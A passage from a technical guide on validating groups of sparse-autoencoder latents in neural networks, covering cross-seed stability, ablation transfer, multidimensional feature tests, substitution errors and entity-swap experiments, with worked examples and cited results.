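(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

The two sets of latents span the same three-dimensional space, but no cosine similarity between them exceeds 0.67, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

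In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Yet the directions of the unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in every SAE.

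They reproduced the effect with artificial data that contained 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane. Different SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly. The SAEs recovered the plane itself, but a latent that represented part of it had a match in another SAE only about a quarter of the time.

The analyst can test a group for this directly. Let Q be a matrix whose r columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the group's directions in the first dictionary. For a latent j in the second dictionary, the share of its direction that lies in the same space is

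‖Qᵀd_j‖².

A random direction scores r/d on average, where d is the number of activation dimensions. For three latents in GPT-2 small, that is 3/768, or about 0.004, so a high score would be strong evidence. But the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied filled the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random regions of that size would overlap a lot. Their result makes shared subspaces plausible but doesn't show that any particular group of ten latents has one.

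Stability helps identify dictionaries that reflect no real structure. The share of stable latents collapsed in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those latents could still score well, so a convincing label can't replace a stability test.

#### Does the ablation carry over?

Latents can point the same way and still fire on different inputs, so a stricter test compares the effects of removing them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applied the test described earlier, with its error limit of 0.25, to the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Each setting had 2,560 pairs of matched latents. The table shows how many ablations the second SAE could reproduce with one latent, up to eight selected latents, or a weighted sum of all its latents.

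| Model and layer | One latent | Up to eight latents | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 | 1,852 |

When the researcher shuffled the matches among trained latents, none of 4,608 ablations carried over, so the successes are not accidental. But selecting up to eight latents instead of one barely helped. It should have fixed many of the failures if they came mostly from one SAE splitting a latent that the other kept as one.

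This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two dictionaries are just different descriptions of the same space. One explanation is that a fixed combination of latents can reproduce the original latent's direction without reproducing when it fires. The two studies also used very different models, and nobody seems to have run the ablation test on groups of latents in a language model.

A cheaper version of the test stops at the layer where the SAE sits. If c is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions, ρ the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations over many inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the error between their contributions is

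1 + r² − 2rcρ.

With equal strengths, c = ρ = 0.9 gives an error of 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25. Both need to be about 0.94 to pass. This version mispredicted the result of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can be extended to groups by adding up the contributions of all the members in each dictionary and calculating the relative error between the two sums.

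The analyst should not present the group as part of the network if its members, their shared space, and the effect of ablating them together all fail to reappear in another SAE.

### Does the group form one shape?

Some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, days of the week run in a cycle, so a network could represent them as points on a circle, with no single direction for "day". A group of latents that together describe this circle reflects real structure, even if the individual latents are arbitrary pieces of it.

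Engels and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They ask whether a rotation and shift can divide a group's activations into two simpler parts, a and b. There are two ways for that to happen:

- The activations are **separable** if a and b are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). The test looks for the rotation with the least mutual information between the parts. Zero means that they separate completely.
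- The activations are a **mixture** if one part is absent on a large share of inputs. The test looks for the line (or, in more dimensions, the flat surface) that passes close to the largest share of the points.

If the parts always share information and no line is close to many of the points, the group is irreducible, meaning it forms one multi-dimensional feature. Simple cases in a plane are easy to calculate by hand. In the table, a point counts as close to a line if its distance is less than a tenth of the typical (root-mean-square) distance.

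| Activations | Least mutual information | Largest share near one line | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, evenly spaced on a circle | 1.95 bits | 2/7 = 0.29 | One two-dimensional feature |
| Two independent quantities, each evenly spread | 0 | 0.08 | Separable |
| Two equally common latents that never fire together | 1 bit | About 0.5 | Mixture |

For the days, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values under any rotation of the axes. The third row shows why the separability test isn't enough. Two latents that never fire together are far from independent, since one must be inactive whenever the other is active, but that doesn't make them one feature.

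Engels and colleagues clustered SAE latents by decoder direction, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and applied the tests to each reconstruction. In GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week and months of the year. They also changed activations within such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions like which day comes two days after Monday, and reported that the answers depended on the circles.

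Later work mostly supports the existence of such shapes but makes them harder to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues found curves, and Bolik and colleagues cite a study that found a helix for numbers. SAEs can split such a curve among latents that don't fire together, so a cluster may contain only part of it. Co-occurrence in text can also produce a circle by itself, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' models. An irreducible shape therefore doesn't prove that the network calculates with it, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues are more convincing than the shape alone.

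The tests can provide evidence against a group by showing that it splits into independent or alternating parts. They can't resolve the three-feature example, because the natural activations of each candidate group lie on a single line, so both groups look like a one-dimensional feature.

#### A perfect direction that never fires

A latent's decoder direction can also closely match a feature's direction even if the latent doesn't fire when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, and it learned to represent 22 of them well. In an SAE trained on the network's activations, each of those 22 features had a latent whose decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's direction. Two of these latents had cosine similarities above 0.999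 but never fired in 500 trials with their feature present on its own.

This happened because the network had stored some features as exact opposites. Feature 8 pointed in the opposite direction to feature 1, and the SAE had one latent for both. The latent fired on feature 1. On feature 8 its value would have been negative, and the SAE sets negative values to zero. Ablating the latent therefore had no effect on feature 8, but forcing the latent to a negative value raised feature 8 in the network's output by about 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature. A monitor based on this latent would miss feature 8, even though someone steering the network could use the same latent to control it.

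The example depends on ignoring the sign, because the signed cosine similarity was about −1, which would not normally count as a match for a latent that can only be positive. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of all 22 features (77%) had a latent that never fired, but the paper identifies only one of those 17 as meeting the threshold. In a rerun, it was three out of 18. Bal's summary is therefore also wrong to say that up to 77% of the features that met the threshold had such a latent.

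In a check on GPT-2, only seven of 83 concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven is too few to estimate a rate. When grouping latents by direction, it is still worth keeping the sign and checking that each member fires on the inputs that the group's label describes.

### Do the members do the same job?

Ablating a group can show that the output depends on it, but ablating groups with different contents can have the same effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend interventions for which competing accounts of a component's role predict different results.

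In a neuroscience experiment, researchers briefly silenced one half of a region that mice use to plan movements, and the activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the animal had to move. Each half could evidently restore the other, which recordings alone or silencing only one half would not have shown.

If a group of latents serves one function, its members should have similar effects when each acts alone. The analyst can turn the whole group off and then switch on one member at a time, so that redundancy doesn't hide the members' effects. In a language model, each effect is a vector of changes in next-token scores. For each prompt, the analyst can average the cosine similarity between the members' vectors. Low or negative similarity is evidence that the group doesn't serve one function.

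Members should also be able to replace one another. Starting from an input on which one member is active, the analyst switches it off, switches another on, and calculates

substitution error = |F(swapped) − F(original)| / |F(removed) − F(original)|.

An error of 0 means that the replacement leaves the output unchanged, and an error of 1 means that the output changes as much as it would if the original latent were removed and not replaced. With only A1 on, F is 2. Replacing A1 with A2 leaves F at 2, so the error is 0. Replacing A1 with B changes F to −1.5, so the error is 3.5/2 = 1.75. Real latents differ in scale, so the analyst should choose the strength of the replacement on one set of prompts and measure the error on another. This test is too strict for latents that cover different parts of one concept, such as days of the week, because they can form a unit without being interchangeable.

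Both tests have to include inputs that break the correlation. On natural inputs in the example, A2 is always on when A1 is, so removing A1 changes nothing and the substitution error has a zero in its denominator. There are several ways to get better inputs:

- Search a large corpus for text on which only one member fires.
- Reword a prompt until one member goes silent, as adjectives did to many of the latents for nouns.
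- Switch the members on and off by intervention, which works even if no text separates them.

The result is more convincing if natural examples and interventions agree, and if there are many trials. Thirty independent substitutions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

| Test | {A1, A2} | {A1, A2, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on new natural inputs | Yes | Yes |
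| Shape of natural activations | A line | A line |
| Switch on each member alone | +2, +2 | +2, +2, −1.5 |
| Remove one member, all others on | 0, 0 | 0, 0, +1.5 |
| Remove the whole group | −2 | −0.5 |
| Largest substitution error, starting from A1 alone | 0 | 1.75 |

### Probe prompting and entity swaps

The most extensive causal test of automatically made supernodes comes from Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They grouped cross-layer transcoder latents in Gemma-2-2B by how the latents responded to varied prompts. For a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the method works as follows:

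1. A language model lists the main concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes four or five new prompts about them with similar grammar.
2. The program records where each latent fires most strongly in each new prompt.
3. Fixed rules give the latent a role. A latent that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts is a detector for that word. One in a later layer that peaks on words like "is" or "the", just before a particular content word, promotes that word. One that fires weakly over many tokens represents a relationship. Most of the remaining latents represent broader concepts.
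4. Latents with the same role and the same associated word form a supernode.

Varying the prompt breaks some of the correlations in the original. On the Dallas prompt, a latent for Dallas and a latent for Texas might always fire together. A new prompt that mentions Texas but not Dallas can separate them.

On that prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a replacement score of 0.53, meaning that 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passed through grouped latents. Its completeness, the share of the nodes' input that the graph explains, was 0.83. A hand-annotated graph scored 0.30 for replacement and 0.70 for completeness.

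These scores depend on which latents the graph includes, not on how the analyst groups them, so they do not show that any group is homogeneous. Putting all 458 latents into one supernode, or assigning them at random to eight, would leave both scores unchanged. The scores also tend to rise as the graph includes more latents, and the hand-made graph had only 21. The comparison mainly shows that the automatic method covered more of the network's computation.

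#### Swapping one answer for another

The swap experiments are better evidence. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the supernodes for the first state and amplifying those for the second. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

A random control used the same number of latents in each layer as the relevant supernodes, drawn at random from outside them. An influence control used the most influential latents in the graph, up to the same total influence as the supernodes.

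| Domain | Swaps tried | Supernodes | Random control | Influence control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes clearly contain information about the right answer that neither control has. Random damage rarely produces a specific new answer, even when it removes the original one. In three of the four domains, the random latents suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did, so an experiment that measured only suppression would have favoured the controls.

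The success rates are best cases because, for each pair, the researchers tried different combinations of supernodes (those for the input, the intermediate step and the answer) and searched for a strength that worked. They ran a similar search for the random controls, so the search doesn't explain the gap. But an analyst using one fixed setting should expect fewer successes. Swapping all three kinds of supernode was the best choice for only 15% of state pairs, so some of the swaps were apparently unnecessary or counterproductive.

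Hand-made groups did about as well as automatic ones. When Texas was the new state, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the hand-made groups succeeded for 38. The hand-made groups covered only the Texas side of each swap because nobody had annotated the other graphs.

A successful swap doesn't show that every member of a supernode has the same effect. The experiment intervenes on whole supernodes, so a few strong latents could produce the entire effect while others contributed nothing or opposed it. To test this, a researcher could split each supernode randomly into halves and check whether both halves have similar effects. Exchanging members between the Texas and Austin supernodes would test the boundary between them, but only if the experiment then intervenes on just one of the two.

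Birardi and Paulo did not compare their groups with those from other clustering methods or test how much the results depend on their thresholds. They worked with one model and one kind of question, which requires recalling two linked facts.

### Which random groups to compare with

Comparing a group with matched random groups, as in the ablation tests, can show that the group matters, but it is weak evidence that the group is homogeneous. Latents picked at random rarely have similar effects, so even {A1, A2, B} might look coherent by comparison. A stricter control replaces one member with the most similar latent outside the group. If the group's results don't get worse, its boundary is arbitrary. To test whether the latents are divided into the right groups, the analyst can compare the original division with one that shuffles the same latents among groups of the same sizes.

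The number of random controls limits how strong the evidence can be. The probability that a group beats all R of its controls by chance is 1/(R + 1), so three controls can't bring it below 25%, and reaching 5% takes 19. Birardi and Paulo used only three random sets per swap, but the pattern held over thousands of swaps. The analyst should also form the group on one set of prompts and test it on another, because any group looks coherent on the data that produced it.

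### From results to a verdict

When the interventions conflict with the other tests, the analyst should go with the interventions. A group that reappears in every sample and forms a perfect line still has to be split if intervening on its members produces different effects. If a group's members change from seed to seed, it can still be worth keeping as long as its shared subspace and the effect of ablating its members together both replicate. The analyst should then interpret the group as a whole, not its individual latents.

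| Result pattern | Verdict | In the three-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| The group or its shared space returns, the members have similar effects alone, and the effects add up | Keep | {A1, A2} would belong here if the output were A1 + A2 − 1.5·B |
| The members have similar effects alone and can replace one another, and removing one does little while removing all does a lot | Treat as redundant: one unit with interchangeable members | {A1, A2} |
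| Members have opposite or unrelated effects, or substitution fails when the correlation breaks | Split, then test the parts again | {A1, A2, B}, which becomes {A1, A2} and {B} |
| The group doesn't return, does no better than matched controls, or never comes apart in any available test | Leave undecided | Both groups, if the analyst has only natural inputs |
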